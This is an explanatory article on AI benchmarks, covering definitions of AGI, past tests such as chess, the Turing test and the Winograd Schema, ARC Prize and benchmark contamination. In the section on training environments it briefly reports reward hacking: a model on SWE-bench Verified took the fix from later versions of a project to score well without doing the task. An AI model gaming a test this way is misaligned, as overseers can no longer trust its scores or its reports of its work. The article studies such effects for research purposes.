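# Benchmarks and the path to AGI: whether they speed it up, and how their creators justify claims about the distance left

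## What benchmarks measure and what people mean by AGI

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with the general ability of a human, although people disagree about what that ability consists of. Some benchmark creators say their tests make AGI arrive sooner, and many treat the scores as a sign of how far away it is. Judging either claim requires knowing how the scores are produced and what the person making the claim means by AGI.

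### How a benchmark works

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of language understanding that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010, is simple enough to show how each part of a benchmark works. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped build it, recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A typical task gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and asks what is too large. The program picks the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" switches the right answer. The testers use only one sentence from each such pair, chosen at random, so a crude rule like "pick the noun nearest the pronoun" is right half the time on average.

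The score is the percentage of correct answers, and it means little without two reference points. Random guessing yields 50%, while people get about 95%, which is the human baseline researchers compare an AI's score against. A hundred questions are more than enough to tell the two levels apart. Kocijan and colleagues estimate that a system with a true accuracy of 95% has around a one in 10<sup>36</sup> chance of getting only 50 out of 100.

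Developers can tune a program to questions they have seen. At the Winograd Schema Challenge's only competition, in 2016, most entrants had built in only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and their programs did no better than chance on new questions. Benchmark makers therefore keep a held-out set of tasks that developers never see. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the Winograd sentences, wrote 60 more in 2015 and held them back. This precaution matters more for today's language models, which learn from huge amounts of web text. If that text contains the test tasks or close copies of them, a problem usually called contamination, a high score may reflect memory.

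By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on the standard collection of 273 sentences. With so few questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about three and a half points, so systems scoring 90% and 92% might be equally good. When the top systems score too high for a benchmark to separate them, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers usually move on to a harder one.

### Three meanings of AGI

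A score can show distance only if there is an agreed destination, and there are at least three candidates.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, sees intelligence as the ability to learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or training data. He gave the example of a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one. With enough recorded play, it could master any video game but would still be useless at everything else. ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, accordingly defines AGI in its *ARC-AGI Series* as a system that can "match the learning efficiency of humans". A test for AGI in this sense has to use problems that neither the system nor its developers have seen before.

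The cognitive view defines AGI by the whole range of human mental abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of its mental skills. The paper's test adapts the batteries psychologists give people and covers ten equally weighted areas, including reasoning, memory and visual processing. It leaves out physical skill and specialised professional know-how, and the paper describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

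OpenAI's charter defines AGI at the level of the economy, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The natural test of this definition is paid work. ARC Prize accepts it as a useful goal but rejects it as a measure of intelligence because, as Chollet argues, enough training can produce the skill. OpenAI has become less specific. In *Our principles* (2026), its chief executive, Altman, restates the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define AGI.

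The same machine can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. A system that does most office jobs well but needs ten thousand times as many examples as a person to learn a new one could satisfy the charter but would fail Chollet's standard. A system that learned as fast as a bright child but knew no chemistry or history could meet Chollet's standard, but it would fall short under both the charter and the cognitive definition.

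Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used several definitions of AGI to assess a real claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under the psychometric and learning-efficiency definitions, and it could not be judged under the economic one without data on how much human labour the systems had replaced. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another reader might score them differently, but the results differed because each definition counts something different.

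After the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

### Speeding AGI up and measuring how far off it is

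In *A North Star for AGI*, ARC Prize describes its benchmarks as both "a driving force for AI research" and "a clear and objective measure of progress towards AGI". These are separate claims. The acceleration claim is that a benchmark makes AGI arrive sooner. Evidence for it has to come from a comparison with what researchers would have done without the benchmark. The distance claim is that a score shows how far AI is from AGI. Supporting it requires evidence that the score tracks general ability outside the test, a property psychologists call construct validity.

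A benchmark can speed up progress toward AGI without measuring the distance left, and the reverse is also possible. The board game Go may be an example of the first. Kocijan and colleagues credit AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, with combinations of self-play and reinforcement learning that greatly influenced later research. They add that nobody thought Go essential to an intelligent agent, since most people are not good at it. Chollet doubted even AlphaGo's influence, because in 2019 he knew of no application of it or its successor outside board games. As an example of the reverse, if a panel examined every new model in secret and showed the results only to a few officials, the exam might measure the distance to AGI perfectly, but no researcher would work differently because of it.

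Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, told Scientific American, in *AI's Achilles Heel*, that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer find problems that humans can do and AI cannot, and that until then it has not. The second claim is safer, because a machine that fails at something almost everyone can do lacks some part of human ability. The first depends on how hard and how imaginatively people look for problems. Neither claim provides a way to measure the distance left, so a rise from 40% to 80% on a test could cover most of it or hardly any.

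Three older tests had proponents who made the stronger claim, that success would be a mark of general intelligence. Machines have passed all three.

### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, argued in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have got to the heart of human thought. A year earlier, Simon had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. The three reasoned that chess demands general abilities, so a machine that played well would need to have them all. Chollet recounts that Newell was still listing these abilities in 1973, among them planning, evaluation, search and several kinds of learning.

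Forty years later, in May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It relied on searching through vast numbers of positions and had few of the abilities on Newell's list. Chollet writes that researchers had learned how to build a chess program, but that neither the knowledge nor the program carried over to anything except similar board games.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that competition in computer chess had done damage. In 1965, the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI. As Ensmenger explains in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, this meant that chess could serve AI as the fruit fly serves genetics, as a simple, cheap subject for experiments that teach something about harder cases. McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming was turning into a sport and a business.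 His *AI as Sport* (1997), a review published a month after Deep Blue's victory, compared it to a genetics in which researchers had bred fruit flies for racing since 1910: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

McCarthy's evidence was a list of ideas that programmers had dropped or neglected because raw computing power won more games. Early programs examined only a few promising moves, as people do. Around 1969 programmers switched to examining every move, because the selective programs sometimes discarded good ones. They also dropped an early Soviet program's ability to recognise a move as similar to one that had already failed elsewhere. Nobody had worked out how to make a program split the board into regions and analyse them separately. McCarthy wanted tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on identical machines,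 so that programs could win only by using better ideas.

McCarthy's complaint is more about acceleration than distance. He thought the contest had sped up progress toward winning and slowed progress toward understanding. But his forecast about methods did not hold up well. He wrote that splitting up the board was "absolutely necessary for Go", and AlphaGo later mastered the game without anyone programming it to split up the board.

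Chollet argues that skill at chess is evidence of general intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and the same ability would serve for other things. A chess program got its skill from its engineers, so the general intelligence involved was theirs. This is his answer to another reading of the chess story, in which critics move the goalposts by deciding that whatever a machine manages never needed intelligence.

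### The Turing test

Alan Turing considered the question of whether machines can think too ambiguous to answer, so he proposed a test to replace it. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. Because the questions could cover almost any field of human activity, a machine would seem to need very broad ability to succeed. If people could not tell it from a human, Turing saw no reason to call only the human intelligent.

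Turing may not have meant his test as a research target. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in Jack Copeland's introduction to Turing's paper, said Turing intended the paper less as philosophy than as "propaganda" for taking computers seriously. Many researchers took the test as a target anyway, and in 1995 Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, called loyalty to Turing's vision "actively harmful" to the field.

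In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) used a simplified Turing test in which each judge talked to one partner for five minutes. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and real humans 67% of the time. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used the three-party version, which is harder because the judge compares a person and a machine directly. The study had 284 participants, and its analysis covers 1,023 games. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, well above the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its games, so they were not merely guessing.

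GPT-4.5 was judged human in 73% of games when it was told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words, and in 36% without that persona. Jones and Bergen (2025) see no reason to discount the pass for this, since developers could train the persona in. But it is a serious problem for claims about the distance to AGI, because the score doubled while the model stayed the same. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they could identify humans more reliably than by most other clues when a partner did not know something. To pass, a model therefore had to hide part of its ability. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, which might have seemed much the same as intelligence in 1950.

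### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Levesque proposed his pronoun questions as a better Turing test, one that was easy to mark and hard to bluff. The rules for writing them excluded questions that a system could answer by simple word association. For example, they ruled out a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Kocijan and colleagues say the designers expected any system that succeeded to have a reasonable amount of common sense and to be able to act intelligently in Turing's broad sense.

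Several colleagues doubted this from the start. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no progress on understanding. The language researcher Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could solve it.

In the 2016 competition, which used related pronoun questions from books, the best of six systems scored 58%. On the original sentences, *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result to 2018, at 57.1%. Vid Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another group's reached 90.1% that November. Both used language models trained first on large collections of text and then on similar pronoun questions.

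Part of the explanation is that the questions gave away more clues than their designers had thought. Other researchers found that word association was enough to answer 37 of the 273. Kocijan and colleagues think the more general mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, machines must too. They also regret that the designers chose a test that was easy to score over one that would have settled more. Programs did not have to explain their answers, since nobody knew how to mark explanations. They conclude that both expectations were false, and that success on the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" toward reliable common sense.

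That was in 2022, and later events complicate it. The technique that beat the challenge, training a large neural network on text, is also the foundation of the GPT models, including the one that led Brockman to conclude that AGI was here. The jump to 90.1% coincided with a real advance, arguably the decisive one, but no one could tell from the score whether it reflected that advance or the clever tricks Hofstadter had predicted.

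## How a public benchmark can speed up research

The claim that benchmarks speed up research rests on a way of organising research that dates from the 1980s. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces it to a funding crisis. For AI's first three decades, researchers set their own agendas and judged one another's work through peer review and slowly forming consensus, as in most sciences. But they also split into rival camps, their projects fell short of the early promises, and in the 1980s funders cut back. The US government then steered the field toward tasks of military and commercial interest on which it could measure progress. Benchmarks let officials who knew nothing of the rival theories see which program made fewer mistakes.

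### The common task method

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho explains in detail why this worked. He describes a contest with a public dataset, a fixed scoring rule, a set of competitors and a public leaderboard. The language researcher Mark Liberman calls this kind of contest a common task. From the mid-1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for many of them, in speech processing, face recognition and other fields.

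A common task makes methods comparable. When two groups test speech recognisers on their own recordings, both can report success, but an outsider cannot tell whose is better without a shared set of recordings and a shared scoring rule. The leaderboard also draws people in. Liberman recalls that entrants in some of the earliest contests fell into a quick cycle of adjusting a model, submitting it and trying again. Good scores can also bring funding, and DARPA sometimes gave winners further research contracts. If the winners publish their code, a rival can rerun it within minutes, change one thing and see whether the score goes up.

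Donoho thinks people tend to overlook shared code. The million-dollar Netflix Prize of 2009 had shared data and a leaderboard, but most teams kept their code private, and some DARPA contests also allowed this. A competitor in such a contest learns that somebody has done better but not how. When researchers share data and code without a contest, they have no agreed problem to solve. Donoho believes that fields with shared data, shared code and a contest advance much faster than others, and that machine learning could not have come so far in a decade without them.

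This is Donoho's judgement after watching the field for almost fifty years. He did not measure the effect, and other things changed in the same period. He estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones appeared. He also cites CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins that has run since 1994 with shared data and methods, and credits it with decades of steady improvement. But the improvement was gradual until DeepMind entered with far more computing power, so a common task can keep a problem well defined for more than twenty years without producing a sudden large advance.

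### What ImageNet shows

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the usual example of a benchmark that changed a field. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet's annual image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and technology companies began spending billions on the same approach, deep learning.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt examines why benchmarks like this one worked in *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked the test data away. Instead they put it on the internet and tuned their models against it for years, which should have made the results worthless. Accuracy figures did change from one dataset to another, even between similar ones, but the rankings held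 up. Models that did better on ImageNet generally did better on other image collections too. When researchers built ImageNot, a dataset designed to differ from ImageNet in everything except size, and retrained the main models of the period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

A reliable ranking is enough to speed up research, because a researcher choosing between two methods only needs to know which is better. Claims about the distance left to AGI depend on the scores themselves, which did not carry over.

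The ImageNot result also limits how much credit a single benchmark deserves. If a very different dataset would have produced the same winners, then the field needed some large shared image test, and ImageNet mattered mainly because it came early. Donoho makes a similar point about AlexNet. Later work found that a different design, which was easier to explain and needed less compute, could have produced the same jump in 2012, and he thinks the investment might have gone to that design instead.

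*The De-democratization of AI* (2020) comes closer to a causal estimate. It uses synthetic control, a method that predicts from comparison cases what would have happened without some event. The paper applies this to the 2012 ImageNet result and the number of papers large technology firms published at top AI conferences. The prediction closely matched the real figures before 2012, but by 2019 the real average was about 180 papers a year higher. However, the 2012 result combined a contest with the discovery that large neural networks could recognise images far better than anything else. Firms might have hired just as many researchers if they had learned this in some other way.

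Few benchmarks have this much influence. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that a large share of research went into a small number of datasets and that many others never caught on. ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a typical new benchmark. Hardt adds that even the rankings have become less reliable with language models. A worse model may rank higher because its training data included more material similar to the test. When a benchmark averages many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order of the top models.

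### ARC Prize as a test case

ARC Prize lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" among the goals of its 2026 competition, and its contests follow Donoho's recipe closely. Entrants write programs to solve unfamiliar puzzles or, in the newest version, small games without instructions. The programs run on Kaggle, a platform for data science contests, without internet access, so they cannot use commercial models such as GPT or Claude. To win a prize, entrants must release their own code into the public domain before they receive their official scores on the private puzzles. In 2024, MindsAI had the top score, 55.5%, but kept its code private, so the first-place prize went to a team called the ARChitects, which scored 53.5%.

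The participation figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ARC Prize's own results announcements. The 2026 figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Year | Teams | Entries | Entries per team | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,430 | 17,789 | 12.4 | 47 |
| 2025 | 1,455 | 15,154 | 10.4 | 90 |
| 2026 (two Kaggle contests) | 8,466 | 98,208 | 11.6 | 708 |

The number of teams barely changed in 2025 and then rose nearly sixfold in 2026. Some teams entered both of the 2026 contests, so the total may count them twice, but even half of it would be almost three times the 2025 figure. Better AI tools may have contributed to the rise by making it easier to enter. Case and Danger say in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a 2026 entry, that Anthropic's Claude models helped with their code and research.

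These counts show interest, but not what the entrants would have done otherwise. ARC Prize (2024) has somewhat better evidence, since it knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI. This implies they had been planning to do something else, though it is unknown whether that work would have done more for AGI. Individual cases can be ambiguous too. Mithil Vakde, an engineering physics graduate in Bangalore, trained a small model on the puzzles for 67 cents. He explains in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that he considers learning from few examples the most important problem in AI, and ARC a cheap way to work on it. The benchmark made his research easier, but he might well have chosen the same subject without it.

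The evidence of copying is clearer. The 2025 winner, the team NVARC, built on the ARChitects' program from the year before. Case and Danger combined NVARC's program with their own, which uses no neural network, and scored 31.53%, compared with NVARC's winning 24% in 2025. In the first mid-contest awards for the games, the second- and third-placed entries had both started from ARC Prize's official template (ARC Prize, 2026). ARC Prize advised newcomers to copy a template or one of the winners.

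### The methods ARC Prize credits to the contest

ARC Prize highlights two families of methods, one of which is test-time training. A language model normally stops learning once its developers finish training it. In test-time training, the program trains the model further on the few worked examples that come with a new puzzle before answering. This method produced the winning scores in both 2024 and 2025.

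The other is the refinement loop, in which a program proposes a solution, checks it against the worked examples and revises it until it fits. The company Poetiq ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in such a loop, which raised the model's score on the second version of the puzzles from 31% to 54% but also raised the cost per puzzle from 81 cents to $31. ARC Prize (2025) says that its benchmark "catalyzed" several open-source methods of this kind, which is hard to dispute for programs written to solve ARC puzzles.

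ARC Prize made a much larger claim in 2024, saying that progress toward AGI had stalled before its contest began that June and that the prize had partly catalysed a shift away from simply making language models bigger. Its examples were AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, and o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. But DeepMind published AlphaProof in July and OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September, too soon after the contest began for it to have prompted projects of that size. The puzzles had been public since 2019 and might have influenced the systems' designers earlier, but showing that would take evidence from inside the companies.

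The dates also make it harder to credit the prize with test-time training. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) places the technique's arrival in 2023 and 2024, so it was under way before the prize existed. Smaller contests using the same puzzles had run in 2020, 2022 and 2023, and may deserve some of the credit. The prize did clearly add money, attention and working code that anyone could reuse.

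In 2025 the frontier labs OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all reported ARC-AGI scores when they released models. It is harder to find a lab that took a method from the contest. Chollet and colleagues expected commercial systems to adopt refinement techniques, but labs seldom publish enough detail for anyone to check. In one case where the method is public, the lab developed it itself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company, puzzled by a low score on the games, turned on two settings in its own programming interface. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other condensed a long history so that the model could keep going. The benchmark had drawn attention to a problem that OpenAI already had the tools to fix. The winning 2026 paper, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, dealt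 with a related problem by giving a model a full record of its game that it could search with code. Because two groups arrived at related remedies, it is more likely that somebody would have found one without the contest.

Contestants also use methods and models from companies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored about 87% on the puzzles and 76% on the games on the public leaderboards. The entry uses an openly released Qwen language model and Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. Tufa Labs, which won the first mid-contest award, attributed its gains to better base models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-crafted tools made its system worse. At least some of the progress on the contest's leaderboards therefore comes from progress outside the contest.

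### Whether benchmarks narrow research

A shared score can also pull a whole field toward one idea. Koch and Peterson compare this to monoculture, in which a farm grows a single very productive crop instead of a variety. If researchers need a record score to publish in the top journals and conferences, their safest choice is to improve a method that already scores well. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of such criticisms, recounts their finding that other approaches to machine learning, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, declined quickly after deep learning became popular around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that reward accuracy alone. Deep learning gets more accurate with more data and computing power, and its weaknesses, such as high energy use and decisions nobody can explain, do not lower the score.

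The choice of test can also decide which method wins. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) took the results of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, and ranked the models again on each of the 70 possible selections of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one ranking, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed on the order of the top three. The effect can last, because a winning method attracts more researchers, who improve it further without finding out what the same effort would have done for the runner-up.

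This seems to conflict with the ImageNot experiment, in which the models ranked in the same order on a completely different dataset. The likely explanation is that the performance gaps between models were larger in ImageNot. It compared the main designs from years of rapid progress, while most of the SuperGLUE models were variants of one design, the transformer. A benchmark may be able to detect a large improvement like AlexNet even if it is poor at ranking models that perform almost equally well.

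Both groups of critics accept that benchmarks have sped research up. Dehghani and colleagues credit them with "incredible progress", and Koch and Peterson conclude that AI's most dramatic advances came largely because the field let outsiders set its goals and accepted narrow measures of success. In their account, the speed and the narrowing have the same cause. Whether the narrowing delays AGI depends on whether deep learning needs something from the approaches that researchers abandoned. Koch and Peterson's history stops in 2021, and later events have weakened the case that it does. Language models have since helped solve some open problems in mathematics, which shows that the dominant approach could go further than it had by 2021, although another might have got there sooner or with fewer resources.

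Designers can also offset the narrowing. In 2025 ARC Prize gave $50,000 for the best paper and $25,000 for the best score. The winning paper described a network with only seven million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns. The network solved just 8% of the newer puzzles, so it would have had no chance of winning on score. The contest also gave a public test to another unfashionable idea, Case and Danger's program without a neural network. The leaderboard still favours large language models, such as the one with 176 billion parameters that Frieder's entry uses.

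### Whether faster research brings AGI closer

A benchmark that speeds up work on one problem brings AGI sooner only if that problem was holding it up. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needs two advances and that separate groups are working on them at the same time. One will take three years and the other five, so AGI is five years away. If a benchmark cuts the first to two years, AGI is still five years away, because the second still takes five. If it cuts the second to four years, AGI comes a year sooner. Cutting the second by three years would save only two, because the first would still take three.

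If work on the second advance cannot start until the first is finished, the total is eight years, and a year saved on either one brings AGI a year sooner. If both are pursued at the same time, a benchmark could even delay AGI by drawing researchers away from the slower problem. If that problem then took five and a half years instead of five, AGI would arrive six months later, even though the leaderboard showed faster progress than ever.

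ARC Prize says it targets the slow part of progress toward AGI. It looks for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, on the theory that these reveal what is still missing. But the slow part is hard to isolate. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to high accuracy on the first two versions of the puzzles, while matching human efficiency still required new scientific ideas. The contest limits computing power to encourage efficiency. Frieder's team met that limit largely by compressing a big existing model and managing its memory better, and concluded that its result came from many separate improvements rather than a single breakthrough. The engineering is impressive, but it may not be the kind of advance needed for AGI.

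Showing that a benchmark caused faster progress would require comparing researchers it reached with similar researchers it did not. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) tries this for a related question, whether Meta's release of its LLaMA language model made other researchers more active. It tracks contributions to the code-sharing site GitHub by about 6,400 language model researchers and 4,800 people working on projects outside AI. The estimated effect is the change in the first group minus the change in the second. Activity among the language model researchers accelerated after the release, but the paper does not make a strong causal claim, partly because GitHub contributions are only a rough measure of research.

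The same comparison would be difficult for ARC Prize, because OpenAI released o1 three months after the contest opened, and o1 would also have changed what those researchers were doing. A funder could run a better experiment by listing similar unsolved problems, giving a randomly chosen half of them a public benchmark and a prize, and measuring progress on all of them some years later with tests that no entrant had seen. The best evidence on whether contests influence frontier labs would be dated research plans and code that showed a team adopting a contest method and what it had intended to do instead. Even then, estimating how much sooner AGI would arrive because of time saved on one problem would require knowing which remaining problems will take longest.

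## What happens when labs train toward a benchmark

A benchmark can influence a lab even if the lab never adopts a contest entry, because it can train its models on tasks like those in the test. This became much easier once labs began using reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful strategies more likely. It works best on verifiable tasks, whose answers a program can check. Benchmark designers favour such tasks too, because they make scoring easy and objective. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that this makes benchmarks easy to train for, and called training on the test set "a new art form".

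### From public puzzles to training data

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the newest version of its benchmark, describes how a lab could train for the first two versions without seeing the private puzzles. Developers ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the developers train the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones, then repeat the process with the improved model. After millions of puzzles, almost any private puzzle will resemble some that the model has practised on, so the model has little left to work out during the test.

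ARC Prize had tried to prevent this by making every puzzle different and keeping the official test set private. That worked against models that could only repeat what they had memorised. Reasoning models can handle puzzles that differ somewhat from the ones they trained on. This is a real improvement, but it also makes the shortcut possible, because practice on public-style puzzles helps them with private ones of the same style.

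ARC Prize believes frontier models have taken this shortcut on both versions, whether or not their developers intended it. Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. People see the puzzles as coloured squares, but language models receive them as grids of digits from 0 to 9. ARC Prize didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours in its prompt, but the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which match the benchmark's own colour code. Randomly matching ten colours to the ten digits would get both of these right only once in 90 tries, and the model had no obvious reason to use colours at all.

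This is strong evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but much weaker evidence that Google used the loop. The puzzles have been online since 2019, and people have written code and papers about them, so Gemini could have picked up the colours from ordinary web pages. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the exposure was accidental or intentional, or measure how much it helped. Two colours in one model's reasoning are also little evidence about other labs.

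According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), Poetiq, the company that ran Gemini in a refinement loop, noticed that many language models do significantly worse on ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles than on the public ones. This suggests that some models had memorised public puzzles, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty. The gap does not support the idea that the loop had made private puzzles easy, because it should then have been small.

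Training on computer-generated puzzles does seem to work. NVARC, the 2025 winner, openly used them heavily to train its small model. To find out how much similar training contributed to frontier scores, a lab would have to train the same model with and without ARC-like puzzles and publish both results.

### Training environments that resemble benchmarks

The resemblance between training and testing is easier to see in coding. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered information from 18 people at AI labs and at startups that sell reinforcement learning environments to the labs. An environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a software project or a copy of a website, with tasks and a grader. In a typical coding task, the model gets a project with a bug and some failing tests. It edits the code, and the grader runs the tests again. SWE-bench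 Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, works the same way.

Some training environments are deliberate copies of benchmarks. Prime Intellect, a company that pays outside developers to build environments, wants some of them to be based on prominent benchmarks. One researcher told Barber and Denain that the best people to create training tasks are probably those who make benchmarks "that actually get used".

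Most people who discussed prices said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000, though rare, complex software tasks can reach $20,000. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a product like Slack can cost around $300,000. The startup Mechanize estimates that training on a task then uses about $2,400 of computing power.

Total spending is less certain. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimated that the company was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year and forecast that labs' spending would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Neither figure shows how much of the money was for tasks that resemble benchmarks. Even $1 billion would be small compared with the roughly $19 billion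 that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026.

Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, thinks benchmarks influence what labs build even when nobody plans it. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that researchers want good scores when a model comes out, so they ask what training would help and "take inspiration from the evals". He was partly repeating what he had heard about other companies. Labs also choose some tasks because customers will pay for them. Barber and Denain found fast-growing demand for office tasks of this kind, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

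Training this way can also teach a model to cheat. Buyers of training environments worry most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model looked at later versions of a project, where it could find the fix. If an environment has the same weakness, reinforcement learning will reward the cheating.

### Three reasons a score can rise

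According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A school exam is much less informative about a class that has spent the year on past papers than about one that has studied the subject.

Training toward a benchmark can raise a model's score whether the model has learned a little or a lot. Suppose its score on a set of bug-fixing tasks rises from 40% to 60%. The model may have memorised the fixes for those particular bugs, in which case it will do no better on new ones. It may have become better at fixing small bugs in well-tested projects but no better at designing a program. Or it may have learned something that helps with many kinds of work, such as checking its results before it stops.

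Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing the test. If the improvement disappears on new bugs of the same kind, the model had memorised answers. If it holds on new bugs but not on other kinds of work, the skill is confined to that type of task. If it also appears on other work, the skill transfers.

ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games in ARC-AGI-3 by replaying moves that people had made, which is an extreme example of memorised answers. It also hired researchers to build harnesses, the software around a model during a test, using three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three, so the harness apparently helped with one unfamiliar game. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this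 result as proof that performance does not carry over to unseen games, but patchy transfer is a better description.

### Memorised answers and narrow skills

Early studies concentrated on leaked test questions. In *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023), researchers further trained small language models on benchmark material, in some cases including the test questions. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) summarises research from 2023 as finding that such leaks make a model do better on the leaked benchmark and worse on unrelated tasks.

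Leaked test questions are only part of the problem. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 openly available language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then trained every model further on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and about 600,000 maths problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap shrank to about half a point on each test, too small to distinguish from zero.

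The newer models had mostly been better prepared. To test whether they had memorised answers, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues changed the format of the questions. They took two other benchmarks, one on school science and one on common sense, that normally do not show the model the possible answers. Researchers instead calculate which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no clear advantage in that format, but they led by 12 and 11 points when the same questions were multiple choice. Removing the answer options from MMLU cut their lead there from about 7 points to less than one.

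Memorised facts or answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mainly become better at multiple-choice questions, a clear case of a skill confined to one type of task. This skill also made progress look greater than it was. After the extra practice, the improvement since November 2023 in scores for a given amount of computing power was only about a sixth as large. However, the models predate labs' heavy use of reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, so later gains may not be as narrow.

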